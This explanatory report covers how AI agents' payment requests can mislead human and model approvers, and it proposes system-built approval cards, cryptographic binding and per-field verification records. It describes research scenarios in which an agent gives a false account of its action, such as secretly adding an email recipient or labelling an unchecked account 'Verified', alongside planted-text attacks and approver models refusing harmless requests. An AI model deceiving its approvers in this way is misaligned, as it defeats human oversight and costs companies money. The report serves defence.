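In the Norden case, the screen shows the payment accurately, but the account belongs to someone else. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, by contrast, authorised signers approved a transaction that did something other than what their screens displayed, and the exchange lost about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency. The FBI lists an announcement from 26 February 2025 that held North Korea responsible.

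Bybit stored customers' funds in a wallet that required several people to sign each transfer. According to Bybit, the signers saw what looked like a routine transfer to the correct address. The transaction they actually signed changed the program that controlled the wallet, which let thieves take control and empty it. Bybit stayed open, but it had to replace the missing funds with loans and purchases while customers rushed to withdraw their money.

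More than one authorized signer took part, but this did not protect the money because they relied on displays that were wrong in the same way. A callback to the owner of the address on the screen would not have helped either, because the owner would have confirmed that the address was correct.

Bybit's loss shows that a false description can defeat careful separation of duties even when the sums are very large, although the case did not involve an AI agent's summary and a blockchain wallet works differently from a bank account. Binding would address this failure, and some payment rules already tie an approval to an amount and a payee, as the next section explains.

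### What payment products let agents do

Current products generally keep a separate approval step, as Coupa's did for the 2,395 payments described earlier. PYMNTS reports that more than 450 customers use Coupa's AI agents of all kinds. These are the company's claims, and they count completed work, not how many payments approvers rejected, how many went to a wrong account or how long an approver spent on a batch. The average payment was about $8,400, so a fraudulent payment of ordinary size would be a tiny part of a batch worth over $1.4 million.

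Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes the approval step in more detail. Stripe, which sells payment software, lets companies give an agent its own tagged access key. By default, when an agent with such a key tries to send money out, issue a refund or convert currency, Stripe interrupts the action and creates an approval request. Stripe completes the action if a reviewer approves the request and changes nothing if the reviewer refuses. A request that nobody approves expires after 14 days.

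In this arrangement, the agent's attempted action triggers the request, so the reviewer does not have to trust the agent to submit one. Most of the violations in *Bank-World* were actions taken without prior approval, and a system that pauses the action itself should prevent many of these. However, an administrator can change or delete the default rules, or require approval only above a certain amount.

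A program can also attach a free-text reason to the request. The example in Stripe's documentation is "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen". An agent with the necessary access could instead write "Supplier confirmed new bank details", and the documentation doesn't describe any check of that text against records. Stripe tells reviewers to examine the request's details before they decide, but doesn't specify how the screen separates the reason from the payment data.

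Under Stripe's "two-party" rule, the only human user of a Stripe account can approve an agent's actions, because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate actor. The rule prevents the agent from approving its own payment. But if the person and the agent both rely on the same email, the approval does nothing to verify the payee's account.

### The absence of a documented AI case

No public loss has yet been traced to a payment request that a company's own AI agent formatted and that misled an approver. The FBI and AFP recount no such case, and the poisoned-invoice story that Auth0 retells is hypothetical. The closest other evidence comes from simulations and laboratory studies.

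In 2025 the FBI received 135 complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI, with losses of $30.3 million, about 1% of the total for that crime. The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, but its examples are of criminals who use AI to write emails or clone voices. A company whose own AI agent had described a forged invoice as verified might not mention the agent in its complaint, and the FBI would then not count the complaint as involving AI.

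The FBI notes that investment frauds with a reported link to AI cost $632 million, out of more than $8 billion for all investment fraud, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The gap alone does not prove this, since many of the other frauds may not have involved AI. The same uncertainty applies to payment requests.

Timing is another reason to expect few cases. The FBI and AFP figures describe 2025, while Coupa reported on its batch agent's first five weeks in August 2026. Companies also have little reason to publicise an embarrassing loss, and a dispute with an insurer or bank may end without a public record.

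Even a company that investigates may lack the evidence to establish that a summary misled the approver. Investigators would need a copy of the screen the approver saw, the agent's log and a record of which checks had taken place. An ordinary payment record may hold only the approver's name and the time of the click. AFP's account of the fake invoices that passed "all approval steps" also doesn't describe what the approvers saw at any of those steps.

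## Approval cards built outside the agent

In the Bybit theft, the signers approved one transaction while their screens described another. An agent that writes its own approval requests could cause the same mismatch. Companies can prevent this with a system-built card, an approval display that software outside the agent's reach generates from the exact payment instruction. Combined with binding, the card ensures that the payment on the approver's screen is the one that runs. The evidence on such cards comes from software audits, formal proofs and simulations, so it is stronger on what the software can guarantee than on how people use it.

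### Two older ideas about screens and signatures

The phrase "what you see is what you sign" comes from work on digital signatures. Cryptomathic, a company that sells signing software, says on its page *What is WYSIWYS?* that its founder, Peter Landrock, and its technology chief, Torben Pedersen, coined the phrase in 1998. They meant that the text on the signer's screen should be authentic, and that the signer should be able to sign a document only if nobody has tampered with it.

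"What you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) is impossible if taken literally. *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, points out that a signer never sees the bits that the computer signs, only one of the possible ways of displaying them. It proposes instead that the signer's display and the recipient's display should have the same meaning, just as a faxed order remains valid if the copy is blurry but complete and unambiguous. *Robust WYSIWYS*, by Josang and Alfayyadh (2008), adds that an ordinary computer is so hard to check for tampering that signing on one is in principle untrustworthy. Their method works directly only for plain text, so a payment, whose meaning fits into a few short fields, is an easier case than a contract with elaborate formatting.

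European law applies a similar idea to bank payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers payments for which a bank must confirm the payer's identity with at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. This check produces a code that authorises the payment. Under the regulation's rules on dynamic linking, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, tie the code to both, and reject the code if either changes. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering.

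For a batch, the code must cover the total amount and every payee. In its published answers to questions about the rule, the European Banking Authority (EBA) states that adding, deleting or changing a single account number must invalidate the code (*Dynamic Linking for batch payments*). The payer must be able to check the list of payees but doesn't have to (*Dynamic linking for batch transactions*). An approver could therefore use a valid code to release a batch of 171 payments without looking at any account number.

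The rule also doesn't specify how a bank must identify a payee. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* gives the account number as one possibility, so a code can be correctly linked to the account ending in 4471 even if nobody has checked whether that account is in Norden's name.

A company can't assume that dynamic linking covers its agent's payments. Banks may skip the two-proof procedure for dedicated corporate payment processes that regulators consider at least as secure, and for payees on the payer's existing list of trusted beneficiaries. Because the rule applies to banks and other payment firms, it doesn't govern what an approver sees before clicking "Approve" in separate payables software that later sends the instruction to the bank.

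### From the agent's request to a signed payment

Kodathala and colleagues built a system that applies both ideas to agents. They call it Agent Step-Up and credit earlier designs for its main parts. It relies on a gateway, a program on a separate computer that controls access to the bank and other services. The agent can send requests to the gateway but can't change it. The Norden payment would pass through it as follows:

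1. The agent asks the gateway to pay 48,600 euros to the account ending in 4471. It may attach an explanation.
2. The gateway puts the request into a standard form, with a fixed set of fields and a declared type for each value. It rejects fields it doesn't recognise and requests with more than one amount.
3. The gateway computes a hash of the standard form. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one.
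4. The gateway consults the company's policy, which can allow the payment, refuse it or require approval. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The gateway builds the card from the stored payment and sends it directly to the approver's phone.
6. If the approver consents, the phone signs the approval with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the agent cannot use.
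7. The agent returns with the reference number, and the gateway executes the stored payment once. If the agent submits the details again and they differ, the gateway refuses.

The standard form is necessary because software can write the same amount as "48600" or "48600.00", which have different hashes. In a Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, three of five sample numbers would have produced different hashes in a checker written in another programming language. Such a mismatch would block a proper payment but not let a wrong one through.

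The phone signs a value that depends on the payment and on the particular approval:

> fingerprint = hash(payment in standard form)
>
> signed value = hash(fingerprint, reference number, one-time number, any standing permission)

If the agent changed 48,600 to 84,600 after the approval, the fingerprint would change and the signature would no longer match. The one-time number and the reference number prevent the agent from reusing the signature for another payment. The computation adds little delay. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a request and 3.4 milliseconds to check a signed approval, excluding network delays and the approver's reading time.

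### The box marked untrusted

The agent's explanation appears on the card in a separate box, closed by default and labeled as written by the agent and possibly false. In the Norden case, "Supplier verified. Bank details confirmed" would go there. The gateway can guarantee that the amount and account on the card match the stored payment, but not that the explanation is true. The signature doesn't cover the explanation.

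The same reasoning applies to field names, because an agent might be able to give a field a name that resembles one of the system's own labels, such as "Verified". The card therefore has a separate section for names chosen by the agent. It also puts every recipient in the title and makes hidden characters visible. It flags first-time recipients, so an approver would learn that the company had never paid account 4471 before.

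However, labeling one part of the card "untrusted" may make the rest look verified, which would be the implied truth effect again, within a single card. The rest can be trusted only as a copy of the payment instruction. The payee's name, "Norden Packaging", would appear among the trusted fields because it is the name in the payment, even though the agent took it from the invoice.

### What the proofs assume

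To look for attacks that nobody had thought of, Kodathala and colleagues tested the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a security protocol for possible attacks. In the model, the agent could choose every request, write any explanation, see all the gateway's replies and send the gateway any message. Tamarin checked 53 statements about Agent Step-Up and several weaker designs, and all had the expected result. For the full design, it proved that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also proved that a payment under an approval runs only if the approver consented to that payment, provided three assumptions hold.

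| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The approver decides from the system-built fields, not the agent's text | The approver consents to a small payment that the agent describes, and a different payment runs |
| Only the approver can register the first passkey | The agent approves its own requests |
| The page that displays the card is honest | The approver reads one payment while the phone signs another |

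The third assumption is necessary because the passkey hardware doesn't display what it signs, so the approver depends on the page.

If the first assumption fails, the agent could describe a payment of 5 to a friend but request a payment of 500 to a thief. An approver who goes by the description would still produce a valid signature for the payment of 500. Anyone who examines the record could establish that the approver's phone signed for the 500, but not that the approver knew they were approving that payment. Kodathala and colleagues keep these two claims separate, and a company investigating a loss should do the same before it blames the approver.

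The proofs also concern the model, not the working gateway, whose roughly 5,600 lines of code could contain mistakes. Proofs also cannot establish that a person reads the card.

### When the agent lies about the payment

Kodathala and colleagues therefore ran simulations with AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks that include planted text meant to divert an agent. They made 609 pairs, each combining a legitimate task with a planted one. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task while requesting the planted action. Simple programs took the approver's place. One compared the display with the user's task, and another accepted the agent's text as true whenever the display included any. The table shows how often the programs approved the wrong action.

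| Simulated approver | Tasks | Agent-written card | System-built card | System-built card without the agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the card with the task | Banking | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Compares the card with the task | All | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Trusts the agent's text | Banking | 67% | 67% | 1% |
| Trusts the agent's text | All | 54% | 54% | 5% |

For the approver that compares, the fall from 54% (95% interval 42% to 65%) to 3% (0% to 11%) is much larger than the uncertainty in either figure. The remaining 3% were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

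This approver is better than any person could be, because it compares each card with the one the gateway would produce for the correct action. The Norden approver has no correct card to compare against, since the company's only source for the new account number is the suspicious email. The 3% is therefore a best case. In a separate set of scripted attacks, the researchers tested false descriptions on a less perfect program, which read only the prominent fields and missed some differences at rates they had assumed. It let through all of the false descriptions on agent-written cards and 10% on system-built ones.

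The system-built card made no difference for the simulated approver that trusts the agent. The card showed the correct details alongside the agent's false account of them, and this approver relied on the false account. Removing the agent's text solved most of the problem. Human approvers probably fall somewhere between the two simulated approvers, but the simulations can't show where. They also didn't test whether keeping the text in a closed box, which takes an extra click to open, works nearly as well as removing it.

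A display limited to the payee and the amount, the two facts in the European rule, did almost as well in the banking tasks, where the approver that compares let through 1% of wrong actions. It did worse when agents also did other work, because it left out details such as an email's text and extra recipients. In a test with honest descriptions, the less perfect program approved 20% of wrong actions with the short display and 6% with the full card. A company whose agent only prepares transfers could therefore manage with a shorter card than one whose agent also writes to suppliers.

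Binding gave the most dependable results. When an approval applied to a whole job or session rather than a specific action, every scripted attempt to change the action afterwards or reuse the approval succeeded. None succeeded against Agent Step-Up, as expected, because the gateway executes only what it has stored.

Showing the card on a phone made no measurable difference. When trusted software displayed the card on the agent's own computer instead, the results matched the phone's in 137 of 140 scripted-test comparisons and in every AgentDojo comparison. The three exceptions came from a different feature, standing permissions. But the researchers never tampered with the computer's display, so they didn't test the main advantage of a separate device. The phone also supplies a signature that an outsider can check.

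Standing permissions let an approver tick "allow similar" and skip later requests of the same kind. They reduced one attack's success rate from 20% to 0% for the less perfect program but raised it from 30% to 70% for a careless one, because one careless click also approved the later actions. The gateway never applies such a permission to a new account, but that would not help the Norden approver, whose first approval would already name the thief's account.

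### Language models as approvers

Some companies let a second AI model approve an agent's actions. Kodathala and colleagues gave 15 language models from nine vendors 23 bad requests and 11 harmless ones, along with the user's original instruction. The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they saw the agent's narration without the card, and 98% when they saw the system-built card. Individual models refused between 13% and 52% with the narration and between 90% and 100% with the card.

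In one test, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when given the agent's description and refused it when given the approval card. One model that approved it wrote that the action matched the user's request "exactly", which was a reasonable conclusion from the description it had.

When the agent's narration repeated a lookalike web address, the models caught it 96% of the time even without the card. With the card, they had the most trouble with plausible substituted values, such as an account number with digits in the wrong order, and caught 88% of them. A model could find such an error only because the user's instruction contained the right number, and the Norden approver again has no equivalent instruction to check against.

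The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, whereas they refused none from the narration. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had used placeholder text in place of real messages, and the card displayed this text while the narration did not. Of the 103 wrongful refusals, 88 cited the placeholder, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. Even if every bad-card refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of the bad requests. Wrongful refusals varied considerably between models. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Luna Pro both refused every bad card, but Gemini 4 Argon refused no harmless ones, while GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39% of them.

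Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. These models apparently relied on the trusted fields when they had them, unlike the simulated approver that believed the agent. That is encouraging for automated review, but no humans took part in any of these tests, so they don't show that people would do the same. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers still approved about a quarter of unsafe requests with the best screen, so 98% would be a poor forecast for human approvers.

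### What existing software provides

A runtime is the software in which developers build and run an agent. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes to find out what their approval features guarantee, testing nine and examining the code of the tenth. They could measure binding, meaning whether the approved action stays fixed until execution, in eight approval features. Three kept the action fixed: those in the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Model Context Protocol, and AutoGen's approval feature for code. One offered partial protection, and in the other four the action could change after approval.

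In five features, the same approval could take effect twice if the software returned a job to an earlier state, which could lead a payables agent to pay an invoice twice. The researchers were able to measure whether seven of the runtimes limited the number of requests within a run, and none did. The lack of a limit is a problem for approval management in general.

By the researchers' reading, none of the ten runtimes produces a signed approval record that an outsider can verify. They usually record an unsigned "yes" in their own data, which would be little help to investigators trying to establish what an approver agreed to. Most also leave the design of the approval display to the developer.

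These findings describe each runtime's documented features, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. The runtimes also change between versions, but in one of them, a weakness that an earlier report had found in releases up to a certain version was still present in the latest release the researchers tested. The audit didn't cover finished payables products, so a company buying one would have to ask the vendor whether the software executes the stored payment or accepts payment details from the agent a second time.

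The researchers also tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard that lets a user sign a "mandate" stating what an agent may buy. None of their attacks on binding succeeded. But the protocol's sample approval card displays a payee name chosen by the merchant, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier. Two different payees can therefore look the same on the card, and the approver may misunderstand what the signature covers even though it works as intended.

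This flaw is in sample code, and the protocol's specification already calls for a trusted display. Payables software could still have the same flaw, for example if a screen names "Norden Packaging" while the signature covers only account 4471. The card should display the account number itself and give the source of any name beside it.

The display was also a problem in a Model Context Protocol feature that lets a program ask the user a question. Two payments with different amounts and accounts produced identical requests. The protocol's specification directs sensitive requests to another mode. Microsoft's approval design was the strongest of the outside designs in these tests, and it doesn't accept a language model's opinion in place of human approval.

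### Web pages and commands that are hard to read

A gateway can build a clear card when the agent sends a structured payment instruction, but some agents pay by filling in a web page, as a person would. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a card for this case. In its design, the browser reads the recipient and amount from the form the agent is about to submit, displays them in a part of the browser that the web page can't alter, and checks the action again at execution.

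The card also shows whether a detail came from the user's instruction or from the page. In the Norden case, this label would show the approver that nobody inside the company had supplied the account number.

In 24 test scenarios with five open models, the card reduced successful attacks to zero. Without it, 68% to 100% of attacks succeeded according to the abstract, or 80% to 100% according to the introduction. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks, and the card wrongly blocked none, so the failures presumably had other causes. As in the AgentDojo simulations, a program played the human approver, so the absence of successful attacks is also a best case.

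Computer commands are harder still, because a short command can start a program whose effects no one can predict from the command's text. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, accepts that no software can explain every action, and instead requires approval software to either display an action's risk or mark the action as uninspectable. The software must never present an action as safe merely because it found nothing wrong. Weng uses the term "silent approval bypass" for a risky action that runs with neither the risk displayed nor the mark.

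Weng tested a prototype on two public collections that other people had compiled. The first contained 1,330 ways of misusing ordinary computer tools. The prototype identified a specific danger in 405, marked 792 as uninspectable, and let the remaining 10.0% pass silently. The second contained 28,798 examples of normal use, and the prototype marked 87.0% of them as uninspectable. In total, it would have interrupted the user for 95.9% of these commands.

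Both problems come from the same list of trusted tools. Every silent pass involved a tool on the list, while most of the unnecessary marks appeared because a tool was missing from it. A longer list would reduce unnecessary marks but let more misuse through. Better analysis can improve both to some extent, and one round of changes had already reduced silent passes from 15.0% to 10.0%. But Weng concludes that software that only examines commands before they run cannot avoid this trade-off.

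An earlier version of the prototype recorded no silent passes on a test set that Weng wrote, even though it missed common kinds of misuse. Perfect scores on a designer's own tests, including the zero for the browser card, should therefore be treated with some caution. The guarantee also requires that every action pass through the approval software and that the agent be unable to interfere with the display. Weng assumes both conditions, but the prototype doesn't implement them.

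The trade-off for commands probably applies to payments too, but the figures don't, since an amount and an account number are much easier to read than a program. Companies could reduce the number of approvals by exempting payments to a list of established suppliers, but a thief who took over such a supplier's mailbox could then exploit the exemption. A payment to Norden's supposed new account would pass without approval if the list held only names, but would require approval if it also held account numbers.

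Weng's "uninspectable" mark is also useful for payments, even though the payment instruction is readable. The gateway can read from the instruction which account will receive the money, but not who owns that account. Under Weng's rule, the software should therefore not present the payment as safe on that point.

### Which account, and whose

Even if the company installed everything described here, a thief who wrote the Norden email would still receive the 48,600 euros once the approver signed. The signed record would show only that the money went to the account the approver agreed to.

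A draft of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation, published by the Council of the EU (2026), draws a similar line. It treats a payment as correctly executed with regard to the payee if the bank followed the account identifier. A bank instructed to send the 48,600 euros to account 4471 would meet that test by doing so, even if the account does not belong to Norden. If the customer supplied a wrong identifier, the bank is not liable for defective execution, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. Separate provisions cover banks that perform the payee check incorrectly. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), the European Parliament had provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December 2026, and most of the rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

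## An approval screen that separates verified from unverified claims

A system-built card shows which account will receive the money, but not whose account it is. To show the owner, the software needs a record of what anyone has checked. The design below builds a screen from that record. Nobody has tested the whole design. Researchers have tested some of its rules in experiments or simulations, but other rules rest on precedent or on reasoning alone.

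### A record for every field

The software stores six things about each field on the screen. For the account number in the Norden payment, the record would look like this before anyone calls the supplier:

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | The full account number, ending in 4471 |
| Origin | An email in Norden's name and the invoice attached to it |
| Check | Callback to Norden |
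| Checker | None yet |
| Time | None yet |
| Result | None yet |

Recording where each value came from preserves information the agent would otherwise lose at extraction, and naming the check prevents a template from changing "match" to "confirmed". One field may need several checks, each on its own line in the record, because "this account is in Norden's name" and "Norden wants its money sent here" are different claims.

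The OpenID standards, which let one online service pass a person's details to another, already solve a similar problem for identity data. *OpenID Identity Assurance Schema Definition 1.0* (Lodderstedt, Fett and colleagues, 2024) puts verified claims in a separate container so that the receiving software can't accidentally process an unverified claim as verified. The container can hold the method of each check, the organisation that performed it, the time, and an identifier that auditors can trace. A companion specification (OpenID Foundation, 2024) treats verification as a property of a claim or group of claims, not of a whole transaction. An email address, for example, may be "self-asserted" or "verified". This is why each payment field should have its own status, instead of one mark for the whole request.

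A payment record should be stricter than the OpenID schema in two respects. Most parts of the schema are optional, so a valid record can name only the set of rules behind the verification and omit the method, checker and time. The schema also accepts documents that the person supplied. That is reasonable for a passport, because a government issued it and a checker can test whether it is authentic, but anyone could have typed the Norden invoice.

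A field that nobody needs to check should have a record too. HL7, which writes standards for health data, requires this in a guide for directories of health services. The record must explain why the item needs no verification and how someone decided that. With such a record, a payables system could distinguish "policy requires no callback for an account already on file" from "nobody has called yet". These standards are evidence that software can keep such records, but they don't show that approvers decide better with them.

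### When a field counts as verified

The software decides the status by a fixed rule. A field is verified at time *t* if the log contains a check *c* that meets all five conditions:

> claim(c) = claim(field)
>
> value(c) = value(field)
>
> result(c) = pass
>
> t < expiry(c)
>
> source(c) ∉ ancestry(request)

A claim is verified when a person or system has checked it for this exact value, the check passed and is still current, and the check used a source outside the request's ancestry. The ancestry is everything the sender supplied, everything the agent wrote, and any entry in the company's own records that someone copied from an incoming message without an independent check. The idea comes from the file-tracing rule of Hossain and colleagues, under which a new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. Their tests support tracing as a way to find forbidden workflows, but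 nobody has tested it as a way to decide whether a check was independent.

Under this rule, a match between Norden's email and its attached invoice never counts as a pass, because both belong to the ancestry. The purchase order is outside it. The rule also covers a thief who sends a new telephone number and, a month later, a new bank account. If a clerk copied the number from the first email without checking it, a callback to that number would not verify the account.

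Most companies will have old supplier records whose origin nobody logged. Treating all of them as unverified would stop nearly every payment on the first day. A company could reasonably start by accepting bank accounts that have long received payment for delivered goods without complaint, since an unpaid supplier would have asked for its money. Payment history doesn't confirm old telephone numbers, so the company would have to check those another way.

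A date alone doesn't show whether a check is still current. HL7's general format for verification records stores when someone last completed a check and when the next is due, and has a separate status for data that needs checking again. For payments, an event can also make a check out of date. Suppose the Norden invoice matches its purchase order on Monday and the company pays a duplicate of the invoice on Tuesday. On Wednesday the match is only two days old, but the company no longer owes the money. Any new payment under a purchase order should therefore cancel earlier matches against that order.

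Changing a value returns its field to "not checked". This happens even if the agent replaces only one digit of the account number and the last four digits are still 4471. The rule extends binding from approvals to the results of checks. Binding worked for approvals in the simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, but nobody has tested it for check results.

The agent may request a check but may never set its result. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, warns that a language model evaluating a request could be led to mark it as low-risk if the model reads the same untrusted content. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's opinion as an optional input. This is a vendor's advice, not a measured result. Kodathala and colleagues provide more direct support, because they tested attacks in which the agent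 chose labels such as "Verified by client". In their tests, the Model Context Protocol showed the user text imitating trusted labels, unchanged, while the tool paid a different account. On their own card, the agent's statement about where a request originated is labelled "asserted by the agent, not verified".

The agent must not choose the inputs of a check either, such as the name in a payee check.

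Software without any AI can also overstate what has been checked. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers, includes sample code for approving expenses. Its "validate" step tests only whether the amount is greater than zero, then adds a time stamp called "validatedAt". Developers are supposed to adapt the sample, but a company that copied it and displayed "Validated at 10:02" would mislead its approvers about what had been checked.

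A person has to supply the result of a callback. The software can limit mistakes by displaying the telephone number on file and having the caller type the account number that Norden reads out. The software then compares that account number with the one in the payment, instead of relying on the caller to tick a box marked "confirmed". This procedure is untested, and a dishonest caller could still defeat it.

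A sentence that combines several claims takes the status of its weakest claim:

> status(sentence) = weakest of status(claim 1), status(claim 2), …, status(claim n)

A failed check is weakest, then a missing result, then a pass. The rule is justified by probability, since several claims together can't be more likely to be true than the least likely of them, and may be much less likely. Three unrelated claims that are each 95% certain are all true only about 86% of the time, so the rule is, if anything, lenient. Nobody has tested it on payment screens, but Google once made a similar choice for Chrome. Garron and Palmer (2015) announced in *Simplifying the Page Security Icon in Chrome* that a page with an encrypted connection but minor errors would get the same neutral icon as an unencrypted page.

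### Four states

| Status on the screen | Meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A current independent check passed | Open the record if in doubt |
| Not checked | Nobody has made an independent check | Make one |
| Check failed | The check contradicted the claim | Find out why |
| Check unavailable | Someone tried to check but got no result | Try again or use another check |

The states should be kept apart mainly because the approver has to do something different in each case. Hossain and colleagues separated "unknown" from "violation" for a similar reason. Convera's file payments show the risk of treating a missing result as a pass. A "close match" from a payee check should count as failed until someone has compared the two names.

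The screen shows each claim's status in words as well as colour, because some approvers can't tell red from green and black-and-white printouts lose the colour. Words are also less open to interpretation than a green tick, which one participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study read as complete confidence. No experiment has compared words with colours for payment approvals.

### What goes where

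The screen should name the check that was done and never display "verified" alone. The best evidence for this comes from research on the browser padlock. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% understood the padlock as a sign of connection security and nothing more. Another 59% expected connection security along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing.

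The researchers also showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar web shop. 74% said they would probably continue with an order when the picture included the padlock, compared with 50% without it. Participants only reported what they would do and had no money at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to approvers. Still, the survey is good evidence that people take a general security mark as assurance about things it doesn't cover. "Name is on the supplier list" is harder to misread this way than "Supplier verified".

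In the same survey, a panel with more detailed connection information reassured participants, even though it did not show whether the shop was honest. Precise wording may therefore not be enough, and a payment screen should name the important thing that remains unchecked as well as the check that passed.

**Mark every field.** This rule follows from the implied truth effect. Researchers have tested it with news headlines but not with payments.

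The approver should see the account number beside the sentence it came from, with that sentence labelled "incoming email". *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a comparable display for agents that search the web. It showed the pages the agent had relied on, with the filters and search terms still in place and the relevant passage highlighted. A reader could see, for example, that the agent had searched the wrong location, and correct it on the page. In a test with 14 participants, the display significantly reduced the time people took and the effort they reported. Less time and effort make checking more likely, but neither measure shows how many errors people catch.

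The screen should also give source text its own status. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026) describes a system that links every sentence and chart in a news story to the code or web page behind it, and notes that these links establish traceability, not factual correctness. Similarly, the sentence "We have changed banks" shows the approver where account 4471 came from, but it is not a reason to believe that the account is Norden's. The source text should be visible without a click, since participants in the study by Ding and colleagues rarely checked citations.

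**The agent's summary** belongs below the facts, in a closed box labeled as the agent's writing. Simulations by Kodathala and colleagues suggest that even this may not separate the summary enough for an approver who trusts the agent. A cautious company could omit the summary whenever a critical field (one that determines who receives the money or how much) is unverified. The approver would lose some convenience, but these payments need the most independent thought. Nobody has compared a closed box with no box for human approvers.

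**Unverified critical fields should appear beside the approval button.** Hossain and colleagues described an action's effect directly above the decision buttons, but they tested this position only together with their other changes. The reason for this position is that an approver may skip part of the screen but can't approve without looking near the button. The text there should also include a way to check each field, such as the telephone number on file.

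### The Norden request redrawn

Suppose the company's software runs every check it can before displaying the request. It finds a goods receipt for the boxes, but the receiving bank doesn't answer the payee check. The approver sees this:

| Field | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Norden Packaging | Verified: name is on the supplier list | Our supplier record |
| Amount | 48,600 euros | Verified: matches purchase order 1182 | Our purchase order |
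| Delivery | Boxes on order 1182 | Verified: goods receipt found | Our warehouse record |
| Account on file | Ending in 4471 | Check failed: the supplier record has a different account | Our supplier record |
| Name of account holder | Norden Packaging | Check unavailable: the receiving bank did not answer | None |
| Confirmation by Norden | Ending in 4471 | Not checked: nobody has called Norden | Incoming email: "We have changed banks." |

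Beside the button stands one more line:

> I have not checked whether Norden uses the account ending in 4471. The account number came from the incoming email. You can check by calling Norden's finance department on the phone number in our supplier record.

The account has three rows because it involves three claims. The failed comparison shows only that the account is new. By contrast, Cloudflare's sample approval card shows only an amount, a description and the requester's name, so the approver would not see an account number.

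The new rules would affect each of the agent's three original sentences differently. "Matches purchase order 1182" is accurate for the amount. "Supplier verified" would become "Norden Packaging is on the supplier list". "Bank details confirmed" couldn't appear among the facts, because one check failed, one gave no result and one never took place. If the software composed the sentence "Pay Norden Packaging 48,600 euros to its account ending in 4471", its status would be "check failed", no matter how many of its other claims had passed.

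Now suppose an employee calls the number on file. Someone in Norden's finance department reads out the new account number, and it matches. A colleague then updates the supplier record. The first three rows stay as they were, and the account rows change:

| Field | Value | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account on file | Ending in 4471 | Verified: matches the supplier record, updated after today's callback | Our supplier record |
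| Name of account holder | Norden Packaging | Check unavailable: the receiving bank did not answer | None |
| Confirmation by Norden | Ending in 4471 | Verified: Norden's finance department read out this number at 14:20 | Call to the number on file |

Two rows have changed to "verified", but both depend on a single telephone call. If the call was flawed, both verifications are worthless, so the row for the account on file lists the callback as its source to avoid looking like separate confirmation. The payee check still has no result, and the line beside the button now reads "Check unavailable: name of the account holder". Company policy determines whether the approver should wait for the bank or release the money.

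### Should an unverified account stop the payment?

A warning leaves the decision to the approver, while a block holds the payment until the account is verified and can't be overridden by the approver. HL7's health-data format lets an organisation set the consequence of a failed check for each item as fatal, warn, record only or none. A company can likewise block payments over some unverified fields and only warn about others.

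A block makes the most sense for new accounts, partly because people approve bad requests even when a screen shows them the facts. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues did so even with the best screen. In the scripted tests, blocking software prevented most unsafe actions. The two results come from different material and aren't directly comparable, but both support using a block. A block also protects an approver who is tired or has just received an email demanding payment by five o'clock.

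The costs are lopsided too. A callback is worth making when

> probability of fraud × loss > cost of the callback

Suppose a callback costs 50 euros, including the delay. Calling before paying Norden's 48,600 euros is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds about 1 in 970, assuming the call would expose the fraud and the company could not recover the money. At the invented rate used earlier, one fraudulent change of bank details for every 100 genuine ones, the expected loss from skipping the call is about 480 euros.

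For an invoice of 300 euros, the same call is worth making only if the chance of fraud is above one in six. That may be a reason to exempt small payments, but a thief could exploit the exemption by splitting a large sum into small invoices. Kodathala and colleagues tested this attack, and their gateway counters it by adding payments together. By default, it requires a fresh approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes. That would catch a burst of payments but not a small invoice every week. If a company does exempt small amounts, it should at least keep the account's status at "not checked" after each payment, so that paying a 300-euro invoice doesn't make the account look verified when an invoice for 48,600 euros arrives.

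Incomplete records are one reason to allow discretion. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, the software blocked every action whose safety it could not establish. With a complete log, one agent finished 83.3% of its legitimate tasks, compared with 86.7% when nothing was blocked. With gaps in the log, the figure fell to 76.7%. The researchers would therefore send unknown cases to a person and state what evidence is missing. A company may also have to decide without full evidence, for example when a small supplier has not answered the telephone for a week and the factory needs its next delivery tomorrow.

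An absolute block could also encourage people to get around it. An employee who can't release an urgent payment may make it through the bank's website instead, or record a callback that never took place. A false callback record is worse than an open exception because it leaves the field marked "verified" for every later payment.

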